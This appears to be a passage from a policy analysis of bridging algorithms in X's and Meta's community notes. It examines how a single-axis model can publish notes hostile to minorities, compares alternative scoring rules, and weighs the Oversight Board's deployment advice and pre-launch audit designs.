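According to X's documentation, the company keeps one axis "to avoid overfitting". The second axis that Andreou and Sirivianos found seemed to represent trust in institutions. Even if a model for a single country found the division between the minority and everyone else, the hostile note might still pass, because the result depends on where zero falls on that axis.

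The 90 percent in the majority rate the hostile note 1, and the 10 percent in the minority rate it 0. If the majority is at −1 on the axis and the minority at +1, a straight line between those two ratings has a value of 0.5 at the axis's midpoint, 0. With the earlier baseline of 0.2, a note needs a score of 0.60, so the hostile note fails.

But the ratings don't fix the zero halfway between the groups. If you add the same number to every rater's factor, you can adjust the note intercepts to keep every prediction the same. The position of the zero therefore depends on regularisation, and the penalty on rater factors is smallest when their average is zero. The majority is then at −0.2 and the minority at +1.8. The same line now gives the hostile note a score of 0.9, so it passes easily.

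The table applies this to all three notes in the example, using a party axis and a minority axis together.

| Note | One party axis | Two axes, zero halfway between groups | Two axes, zero at the average rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Hostile to the minority | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Accurate, defends the minority | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

If zero is set at the halfway point, the two-axis model scores the partisan and hostile notes below the threshold and the accurate note exactly at it. If zero is set at the average rater, each note's score is just its average rating, so the model gives the same results as an ordinary vote.

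In practice, the zero might fall somewhere in between, because the penalty on note intercepts can pull it away from the average rater. But centring on the average rater cuts the mean squared rater factor from 1 to 0.36, which pulls the zero strongly toward that rater. The hostile note fails only if the zero is more than 40 percent of the way from the majority to the minority, and the average rater is only 10 percent of the way. The problem is barely noticeable when the two sides are about equal in size, as in American party politics.

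Limiting how far a note can lean would be safer than relying on its intercept, because a note's factor is the slope of the line, which stays the same wherever the zero is. X already requires the factor on its single axis to be between −0.5 and 0.5. If the groups were equally far apart on both axes, the hostile note would lean as strongly on the second axis as the partisan note does on the first, so a similar limit there would stop it. The accurate note leans less than half as much and would stay within the limit, but its score of 0.46 would still keep it hidden.

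A rule that limits a note's position on each of two axes also has to fix the axes' direction, since rotating both together leaves every prediction unchanged. Andreou and Sirivianos point the first axis towards the largest disagreement. Notes about immigration then spread almost entirely along that axis, while notes about Israel and Gaza spread diagonally across both. X could avoid having to choose a direction by limiting a note's total distance from the centre, which rotation doesn't change.

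The two sides of the second axis are also hard to define. Among raters with at least 50 ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found two camps on the first axis but a continuous spread on the second. Requiring approval from both sides would therefore mean dividing people who hardly differ. The researchers leave the choice of rule open, noting that requiring agreement on both axes would be stricter than the present system, while accepting agreement on either would be looser. In the example, the looser rule would publish the hostile note because the parties agree about it.

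### Approval from every group

Polis, the consultation tool, ranks comments by how much support they have in each group of participants. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, Polis takes the number of people in each group who agree with a comment and adds 1, then divides this by the number who voted on it plus 2. The additions keep a few votes from counting for too much. Polis then multiplies the results for all the groups to get the comment's score. This is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority", since even a small group can keep a comment's score low if its members unite against the comment.

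Without the added votes, the hostile note scores 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 because the minority vetoes it. But the accurate note scores only 0.2 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.12, because bloc A mostly rejects it. A note that 60 percent of every group approved would score 0.22, so any threshold that requires moderate agreement blocks both notes and leaves the false claim about the minority uncorrected.

A threshold of 0.1 would separate the two notes, but it would also admit notes that hardly count as bridging, such as one liked by everyone in bloc A and the minority but by only a tenth of bloc B.

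A simpler rule scores each note by its approval in the group that likes it least. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, works this way. The hostile note again gets 0 and the accurate one gets 0.2, so the outcome is the same.

The two rules can disagree about other notes. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, give the example of 60 approvals split between a group of 70 people and a group of 30. The lowest-group rule gives the best score when 60 percent of each group approves, which is 42 people in the large group and 18 in the small one. Multiplication gives the best score when 30 people in each group approve, which is everyone in the small group but less than half of the large one. The difference may be small with real data, as *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that the two scores closely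 tracked each other in Polis conversations with two groups.

Neither rule works well if hardly anyone from the minority votes. Suppose 45 people from each bloc vote but only two from the minority do. With Polis's added votes, the hostile note scores 0.24 and the accurate one 0.10. The accurate note would rank higher only if at least seven members of the minority voted.

### Where the groups come from

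These calculations assume that the system has a record of who belongs to the minority. Polis doesn't collect that information and instead clusters people by their votes. In the example, the minority usually votes with bloc B, so the software could easily put them in the same cluster. A veto would then no longer protect the minority, and the hostile note would score 0.82 and the accurate one 0.13.

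Blair and colleagues show how much the results can depend on clustering. They applied Polis's method to voters' approval of the 12 candidates in the 2007 French presidential election. It ranked François Bayrou, a centrist with broad support, 11th, while both measures they propose ranked him first. In their tests, Polis's rankings also became unreliable when fewer than half of the possible votes were available. The median Polis conversation they looked at has 15.5 percent of possible votes. Andreou and Sirivianos's Community Notes data has less than 0.01 percent of possible ratings, so clustering note raters could be much harder.

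Blair and colleagues use every comment as a possible dividing line, to avoid relying on one set of groups. Each comment splits participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. The method measures how well another comment does on both sides of that split, then averages the results over all the splits. It needs no labels, and its rankings were much less affected by missing votes.

The average still gives more weight to common disputes. Suppose 40 notes split the raters by party and five split the minority from everyone else. Applying the lowest-group rule within each split gives the hostile note an average of 0.73 and the accurate one 0.22. The accurate note would score higher only if the splits over the minority carried more than 60 percent of the total weight. Blair and colleagues suggest that human moderators or a language model could give more weight to substantial comments.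 This could help, but somebody would again have to decide which disputes matter most.

The alternative is to ask people which group they belong to. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes how more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders produced joint statements in 2024, each with at least 84 percent support on every side. This is good evidence that bridging based on self-declared groups can work in a violent ethnic conflict, though the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part.

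Even there, the organisers didn't rely on the lowest-group rule alone. They also had data on characteristics such as age, gender and religiosity, and a promising statement could fail because the software predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one subgroup would dislike it. So they accepted statements that did well on a version of the Community Notes score too. The participants then voted again on the final statements. On X, also accepting notes by that score would undo the minority's veto, because the hostile note does well on it.

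Groups within groups cause a similar difficulty. The project held separate dialogues for Israeli Jews, for Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and for Palestinian citizens of Israel. If it had counted the last group as Israelis, and they had made up a fifth of the Israeli participants, a statement they all rejected could still have had 80 percent Israeli approval. But every group contains smaller ones, and each additional group with a veto makes it harder to publish anything. If the groups' approval rates are multiplied together, a note that 80 percent of every group approves scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

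### Choosing groups and recording membership

The peacebuilding team chose its categories by asking which divisions were likely to matter, what it needed to know to check whether participants were representative, and how much it could record without making people identifiable. People from all sides reviewed the questions. A company with users in dozens of countries would find it hard to do this in each one.

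In India, X could borrow the government's categories, but the dispute over the university equity rules was partly about whether protection from caste discrimination should cover only Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. X would be taking a side if it gave a veto to those groups alone. If it also gave one to the general category, upper-caste raters could block accurate notes about caste discrimination.

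A record of contributors' caste or religion would also endanger them if someone hostile obtained it. An Indian official has already said that a court might look at who contributed to a note. X could make the question voluntary, store the answers separately and keep them out of its public data. But outsiders could not then check whether X had applied the rule correctly, which would weaken one of Community Notes' main safeguards.

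Learning groups from ratings removes the need for a questionnaire and reduces the danger without eliminating it. If an axis separates a minority from everyone else, it can be used to list the accounts that probably belong to that minority, and anyone can fit this kind of model to X's public ratings. The data uses pseudonyms for raters, which makes it harder to connect a rating history to a person.

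People can also lie about their membership, and a veto gives them a reason to. If 10 members of the minority reject a hostile note, 15 impostors who approve it would raise the group's apparent approval to 60 percent. Checking people's claims would reduce this risk but require even more sensitive records.

### Recruiting and reweighting raters

Some communities mainly need more raters. X published 7.76 percent of Greek notes in Andreou and Sirivianos's data, compared with 10.85 percent of all notes. Adjusting for the number of ratings per note raised the Greek rate to 11.68 percent, but raised the Hindi rate only from 8.39 to 9.29 percent, so recruitment alone might not close the gap for Hindi. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate recommends recruitment drives in South Asian languages six to eight weeks before elections, with attention to regional, political and rural-urban diversity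 so that no bloc dominates.

New raters also have to feel free to disagree. In September 2022 the platform introduced the rating score, which contributors earn by matching the eventual verdicts. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared contributors before and after this change. The share of raters on the smaller side of the learned axis fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and their agreement with a note's position on the axis fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

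The researchers interpret this as minority raters conforming to protect their standing. That is plausible, and people who were active before the change shifted more than newcomers did. But Elon Musk took over Twitter in the same period, and Community Notes opened to many more people, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole change. The minority in this study is the smaller political side, not an ethnic or religious group, though a small persecuted group would presumably have at least as much reason to conform.

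Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by consistency. Their method fits the usual model and gives more weight to people whose ratings vary less around its predictions. Someone can regularly disagree with the majority and keep their influence, as long as the model can predict the disagreement. The method predicted ratings better than X's algorithm did.

Giving less weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts poorly could backfire if the model's axis doesn't represent the minority's division, because the minority's objections would then look like inconsistency. Suppose the model's typical error is 0.3, but its error is 0.8 when a minority rater rates notes about the minority. If these notes make up 5 percent of what the person rates, the person's weight falls to about three quarters of everyone else's. If they make up 30 percent, it falls to about a third. Minority raters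 would lose more influence the larger the share of their ratings that went to notes about their own group.

X could instead give extra weight to members of a group it knew to be underrepresented. This might work for caste in India. In the earlier calculation about the notes on Amit Shah's remark, the note passed if people outside the general category made up no more than 34 percent of the raters. If they were a fifth of the raters, counting each of their ratings slightly more than twice would block it. In the three-group example, each minority rating would have to count more than 18 times. Few people would accept that as fair, and it would make impostors very powerful.

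### The cost in published notes

Most of these repairs add a condition to a system that already publishes few notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 85 percent of notes calling a post misleading never got a verdict and 12 percent reached Helpful status. Laprevotte gives a more recent figure of 9 percent for X, and 6 percent for Meta.

Requiring ratings from every group could keep an especially large number of notes from being shown. To get five ratings from a group that supplies a tenth of the raters, a note needs about 50 ratings in total. Only 42 percent of the notes in Andreou and Sirivianos's data had that many, and the data already excluded notes with fewer than five ratings. For a group that supplies a twentieth of the raters, a note needs about 100 ratings, which 24 percent had. X could block fewer notes by applying the requirement only to notes about the group, but it would need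 a reliable way to identify those notes. The group could then also block accurate notes about its own leaders.

Laprevotte proposes a rule for publishing more notes. It compares a new note's ratings with those of notes X has already published. The new note passes if, on each side of the axis, it has at least as much support as, and no more opposition than, a set number of earlier notes, and if it meets some further safeguards. In a test on 857,256 notes, the rule published about three quarters of the notes that X had published, plus 35,945 that X had not. A sample of raters judged these additions about as favourably as the notes that only X's system published.

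This could allow a stricter rule for notes about minorities. But Laprevotte's method still divides raters into two sides of one axis, so it doesn't deal with axis mismatch. It also ignores a note's subject when comparing ratings, so a hostile note that both parties liked could pass because they had once liked a note about a phone scam.

### Fact-checkers and hate-speech review

Some protection has to come from people whose decisions don't depend on bridging, such as reviewers who know the local language and could stop abusive notes. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, X already holds a note for human review if a check detects hate speech. But The Mooknayak has reported insulting notes under Indian politicians' posts, which suggests the checks miss some abusive notes. The Center proposes regional experts for extreme cases and a filter for name-calling, but warns that too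 much moderation could introduce its own bias.

Hate-speech review would be less useful against a calm but misleading note. For example, the claim that policies favouring disadvantaged castes violate India's Constitution contains no slur, and a reviewer would need legal knowledge to see why it is wrong. A fact-checker could catch the error before the note appeared.

Fact-checkers could also publish the kind of accurate note that every bridging rule struggles to approve. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, in a comment quoted by the Oversight Board, suggests a "fast lane" in which a platform automatically approves certified fact-checkers' notes, gives their votes more weight or has them check each other's notes.

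Automatic approval is much more promising than heavier votes. In the three-group example, fact-checkers at bloc A's end of the axis would need about 40 percent of the voting weight there to get the accurate note published. If the algorithm placed them at bloc B's end, even having all the voting weight there would only just bring the note to the threshold. With automatic approval, bloc A's opposition wouldn't stop the note from being published.

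That is also the main objection to it. ISD argues that the breadth of Community Notes can build trust among users who are sceptical of top-down interventions, and some of them would see a fast lane as one of those interventions. Fact-checkers also make mistakes and disagree, as they did in India over Modi's account of Manmohan Singh's speech. Platforms could label fact-checkers' notes separately so that readers don't mistake an expert judgment for agreement between people who usually disagree.

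Fact-checkers have another advantage where few people volunteer. Stewart and colleagues point out that a bridging algorithm can't correct omissions, so if nobody writes notes in a language or on a topic, those posts go unchecked. An organisation can assign someone to look for false claims in Marathi or Sinhala, but it has to pay them. The Oversight Board cites media reports that Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026, but with less funding.

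## Deciding in which countries to deploy

Meta has suggested that community notes will eventually replace its fact-checkers abroad, so its choice of countries affects both notes and fact-checking. Before expanding, it asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out and how to weigh the reasons against one another. The Board accepted the request on November 19, 2025, and published its opinion on March 26, 2026.

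Meta proposed five factors of its own: limits on free expression, the lack of a free press, government restrictions on the internet, low digital literacy, and whether a country's contributors disagree in the way the algorithm requires. By the last factor, a country whose two main parties quarrel constantly looks like a good candidate, even if supporters of both are hostile to the same minority.

Meta also asked the Oversight Board not to examine the product's general design or how the algorithm operates. The request was understandable because Meta was still changing the product, but it is hard to judge whether an algorithm suits a country without knowing how many axes of disagreement it can represent. The Board discussed the algorithm's single axis anyway, and said that a version with several axes could change which countries Meta should withhold the product from.

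The Board relied mainly on research about X because it had little evidence about Meta's own system beyond a few confidential figures from Meta, such as the number of published notes and the average time to consensus in the United States. To prepare for the American launch, Meta had reviewed academic studies, but it didn't indicate that any of them dealt with human rights harms.

### The Board's country factors

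| Situation in the country | The Board's advice |
|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Leave out at first, until Meta shows that it can protect contributors' privacy |
| Major election | Don't launch before or during it if safeguards are insufficient |
| Crisis or protracted conflict | Don't launch |
| History of large disinformation networks | Leave out at first |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Leave out |
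| Languages that Meta can't yet support | Delay |
| Violent divisions that don't fit a single axis | Use "extreme caution" |

The last factor concerns axis mismatch. The Board has in mind countries where differences of language, ethnicity and religion shape political life, and where the algorithm might bridge a division that has little to do with the violence. It wants Meta to start in places similar to those where it already has data and safeguards, and to test the system in different settings as it expands, but not to exclude these countries automatically.

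This order limits the damage if something goes wrong, but success in countries that resemble the United States is weak evidence about countries that don't. A test could succeed in a country with one dominant party divide without revealing anything about caste. Meta also has to decide what counts as similar. Mexico and Guatemala are similar in language, since Meta's American system already works in Spanish, but Guatemala's division between indigenous and non-indigenous people is unlike the party divide the system was built for.

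The Board also advises Meta to give more weight to harms that community notes could cause, such as when a published note incites hatred of a minority, than to harms they might fail to prevent, such as when an accurate note never appears. The weighting isn't absolute, and the Board says several moderate problems can together justify leaving a country out.

The distinction makes sense if launching community notes changes nothing else. Without community notes, the hostile note wouldn't exist, while the false claim would have gone uncorrected anyway. But if Meta ends fact-checking when it launches notes, some false claims lose a correction they would otherwise have had. The launch causes that harm, so it should get the heavier weight.

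Harm from a published note is also hard to undo. When the Board wrote its opinion, users couldn't appeal a note on their posts. Meta was considering letting them request more ratings, but this would hardly help a member of a minority if the extra raters came from the same two hostile blocs.

### How polarised a country is, and over what

For most of its factors, the Board suggests published rankings that Meta could consult, such as Freedom House's reports on political and internet freedom. For social division, it suggests Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project whose measures include how polarised countries are. The Board admits that these data offer "less insight into the nature of polarization".

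Polarisation scores don't measure what people are divided over, which is a serious limitation because axis mismatch depends on it. Two countries could have the same score even though the parties in one disagree about a minority and the parties in the other are both hostile to it. A bridging system is more dangerous in the second country, yet that country could even get the lower score, since widespread agreement against a small group does not look like polarisation.

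Selway's measure of how much a country's cleavages cut across each other would be more useful than a count of its ethnic groups, because it can show when a party divide is likely to hide an ethnic or religious one. A count doesn't show which groups are rivals. Chewas and Tumbukas, for example, are allies in Zambia but rivals in Malawi. However, Selway's measure describes a country's whole population, and the people who rate notes may be very different.

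The Board says Meta should ask experts on highly polarised countries whether the algorithm captures the important divisions. Meta should probably ask about less polarised countries too, for the reason just given. Local experts can explain which divisions have led to violence, but someone has to look at the ratings to find out which division the algorithm has learned.

### Meta's reply and the Latin American test

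Meta replied that it was "implementing in part" the Board's recommendation. On its *Community Notes PAO* page, updated on June 5, 2026, Meta acknowledges the advice to weigh direct harms more heavily and to wait until it has reduced them. It says its criteria "may include" a risk matrix and promises to keep the Board informed. It makes no specific commitment about social division.

The opinion isn't binding. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Meta had committed to implement, or explore implementing, 80 percent of the Board's 326 recommendations up to December 2025. That figure is generous, because Meta may explore a recommendation and not implement it.

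On September 9, 2026, Meta began testing community notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, including large ones such as Mexico and Argentina and small ones such as Costa Rica. According to *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026), an AFP report in the Buenos Aires Times, people could sign up as contributors, but during the test the public would not see any notes and fact-checking would continue. Meta left out Brazil, its largest market in the region, and gave no date for a full launch.

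The Oversight Board (2026) responded the next day that the risk factors it had described "certainly exist" in some of these countries. It had not yet received the first report on Meta's criteria. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026), the International Fact-Checking Network pointed to the detention of dissidents in Nicaragua, disinformation networks in El Salvador and Ecuador, and long-running instability in Venezuela.

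Testing notes in a repressive country puts contributors at risk even if Meta doesn't publish the notes. A Nicaraguan who rates notes about the government still creates a record of political opinions. Testing does protect the public, since a hostile note can't mislead them if only contributors see it, and the Board had asked for careful testing. But the Board also wanted evidence that Meta's privacy protections could withstand a simulated attack before Meta introduced notes in repressive countries, and the same reasoning applies to recruiting people there for a test.

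The American test lasted three weeks. The Latin American one has taken longer. *Las notas comunitarias de Meta y los riesgos para los derechos humanos*, a column by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, still called it a pilot on November 6. It is unclear whether Meta has since begun publishing notes in any of the sixteen countries.

Meta has also not said what publication rate, speed or coverage of viral falsehoods would be good enough, or what result would persuade it to keep fact-checkers in a country (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). Without such criteria, Meta could judge almost any result a success after the fact.

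### Supplement or replacement

Most fact-checkers who object to the expansion don't object to community notes themselves. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checking organisations, says notes could be valuable if they complement independent fact-checking. EFCSN (2026), the European fact-checkers' network, also wants Meta to use both. These groups have an interest in the outcome, since Meta pays for fact-checking and 14 organisations take part in its programme in the region.

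Their main argument is still a good one. Contributors need reliable sources, and they often cite fact-checkers. ISD refers to research by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, which found that fact-checking organisations were the third most common source in X's notes, and that notes citing them appeared 90 minutes earlier on average. If Meta cuts fact-checkers' funding, it may also weaken the notes meant to replace their work.

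Some evidence suggests that community notes and fact-checking correct different posts. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* found that 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 had a community note. On X, the figure was 20.5 percent. Meta answered that community notes label twice as many American posts per day as fact-checking did. Both claims could be true, because Indicator measured how many of one bureau's fact-checked posts had notes, not how many posts had notes in total. But more notes on other posts would not make up for missing notes on vaccines or voter fraud.

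Comparisons of volume are less informative. Mündges compares Meta's figure of 50,000 American notes over about a year and a half with more than 49 million fact-checking labels in the European Union in 2025. But a single fact-check can produce thousands of labels, because Meta automatically applies it to copies of the same claim, whereas each copy needs its own note. Labelling copies automatically is an advantage for readers, but the higher count doesn't mean that fact-checkers investigated a thousand times as many claims.

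One objection to caution is that it can leave people with no correction at all. The Oversight Board acknowledges that some countries, languages and subjects have few or no professional fact-checkers. Even where fact-checkers exist, they never review most of the posts in their queue. The Board also considered whether people in repressive countries could use notes to challenge official claims, if their anonymity is protected. Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board’s Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout*, which supports the opinion, concedes that some advocates of free expression see fact-checking as paternalistic and crowdsourced notes as more democratic.

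Meta's rules strengthen this objection because they exempt politicians' posts from fact-checking but allow community notes on them. If Narendra Modi repeated on Facebook his claim about Congress and Muslims, an Indian fact-checker couldn't get Meta to label the post, but a contributor could propose a note. On X, letting contributors write notes on politicians' posts also led to the misleading notes about Amit Shah's remark.

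Withholding notes may harm a threatened minority less than it seems, because bridging tends to hide accurate notes about divisive subjects anyway. The greater loss would be notes about scams, health rumours and fake videos, on which people can agree more easily. Meta could try to keep these by first launching notes on a limited range of subjects. LatamChequea (2025) similarly recommended pilots restricted by country and topic. Meta would need a reliable way to sort posts by subject in each language, and this approach would be safe only if fact-checking continued for the other subjects.

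### What a pre-launch audit would measure

The Board wants Meta's tests to cover contributors' anonymity, coordinated manipulation, language representation and participation, and it urges Meta to publish the results before launching. Meta has promised to check how the bridging algorithm works in the local context. Neither has specified the measurements or set numerical limits. Apart from these requests, the audit design below is inferred from how the algorithm works.

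An audit could begin by comparing raters' positions on the learned axis with their party, religion, ethnicity, language and, where relevant, caste. This would require a voluntary, confidential survey. With 1,000 respondents, 100 of them from the minority, the AUC for predicting minority membership from axis position would have a margin of error of about 0.06. With 100 respondents, 10 of them from the minority, the margin would be about 0.19, which is too wide to be much use.

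A good overall AUC could also be misleading. In the earlier example of three groups, the minority is at bloc B's end of the axis, so the axis separates a randomly chosen member of the minority from everyone in bloc A and nobody in bloc B. The AUC is 0.75, which looks respectable, yet the hostile note passes easily. The auditors should therefore also compare minority and majority raters who usually vote the same way. In the example, that AUC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

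The next step would be to find out how notes about minorities fare. A panel that included members of the minority could judge the notes without knowing their scores. The auditors could then check which of those notes the algorithm would have published. Panel members would sometimes disagree, as people did about Korean schools in Japan, so the auditors should report disputed notes separately.

A short test might not produce enough notes to measure how often the algorithm passes hostile ones. In roughly its first six months, the American programme produced about 15,000 notes, or roughly 1,800 every three weeks. At the same rate per person, Costa Rica would produce about 27 notes in three weeks. If 5 percent of notes concerned a particular minority, only one or two of the 27 would. Even if the auditors found 60 hostile notes and the algorithm rejected them all, the true pass rate for hostile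 notes could still be as high as 5 percent.

Meta could add test notes adapted from notes people have written on X. It would have to tell contributors about this, since some of them would be reading hostile notes about themselves.

Auditors should also check which posts reach contributors. Meta told the Board that it orders the rating feed by how recent a note is and how many views the post has, so a rumour circulating in a small community could get little attention from contributors. Meta also shows a post less in the contributor interface if its software predicts that the post breaks its rules. A post that comes close to hate speech might therefore be less likely to get a note than a milder one.

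Finally, the audit would have to find out whether members of the minority are taking part and whether their absence changes the results. The auditors could recalculate the scores as if each group's share of raters matched its share of the population. If this changed the verdicts, as it might for caste in India, Meta should recruit more raters from the underrepresented groups before launching. If the minority is too small for its ratings to change the verdicts, Meta needs another safeguard, because recruitment won't protect it.

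| What to test | Result that should stop a launch | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors' anonymity | A simulated attack identifies contributors in a repressive country | The Board's condition, with the precise limit inferred |
| Languages | A major language group can't write or rate notes | The Board's advice to delay |
| What the axis separates | None by itself, but a mismatch makes the next test essential | Inference, consistent with the Board's rejection of automatic exclusion |
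| Notes about minorities | Hostile notes pass more often than misleading notes on other subjects | Inference |
| Minority raters | Counting groups by their share of the population changes which notes about the minority pass | Inference |

The table doesn't include a low publication rate. Under the Board's weighting, a low rate is a reason to keep fact-checkers, but not necessarily to withhold notes. A country where accurate notes about a minority rarely pass could still have community notes if hostile notes don't pass either and someone else corrects the false claims.

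In some countries, nobody could safely carry out this audit. Asking Nicaraguan contributors about their politics, for instance, could endanger them if their answers leaked. That is a reason to leave such countries out rather than deploy there without the information.

Meta also shouldn't be the only one to interpret the results. LatamChequea has asked for independent regional experts to do so, and the Board wants researchers to have data comparable to what X publishes. The European Union has a partial precedent. Jahangir reports that independent auditors there check each year whether platforms have kept their commitments under a code on disinformation, though these audits don't examine what a bridging algorithm has learned.

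A country that passes before launch could fail later, for example if a war changes who rates notes and what they disagree about. Meta would then need to be able to suspend the system quickly, but it told the Board that it had not developed provisions for adapting or suspending community notes in a crisis.
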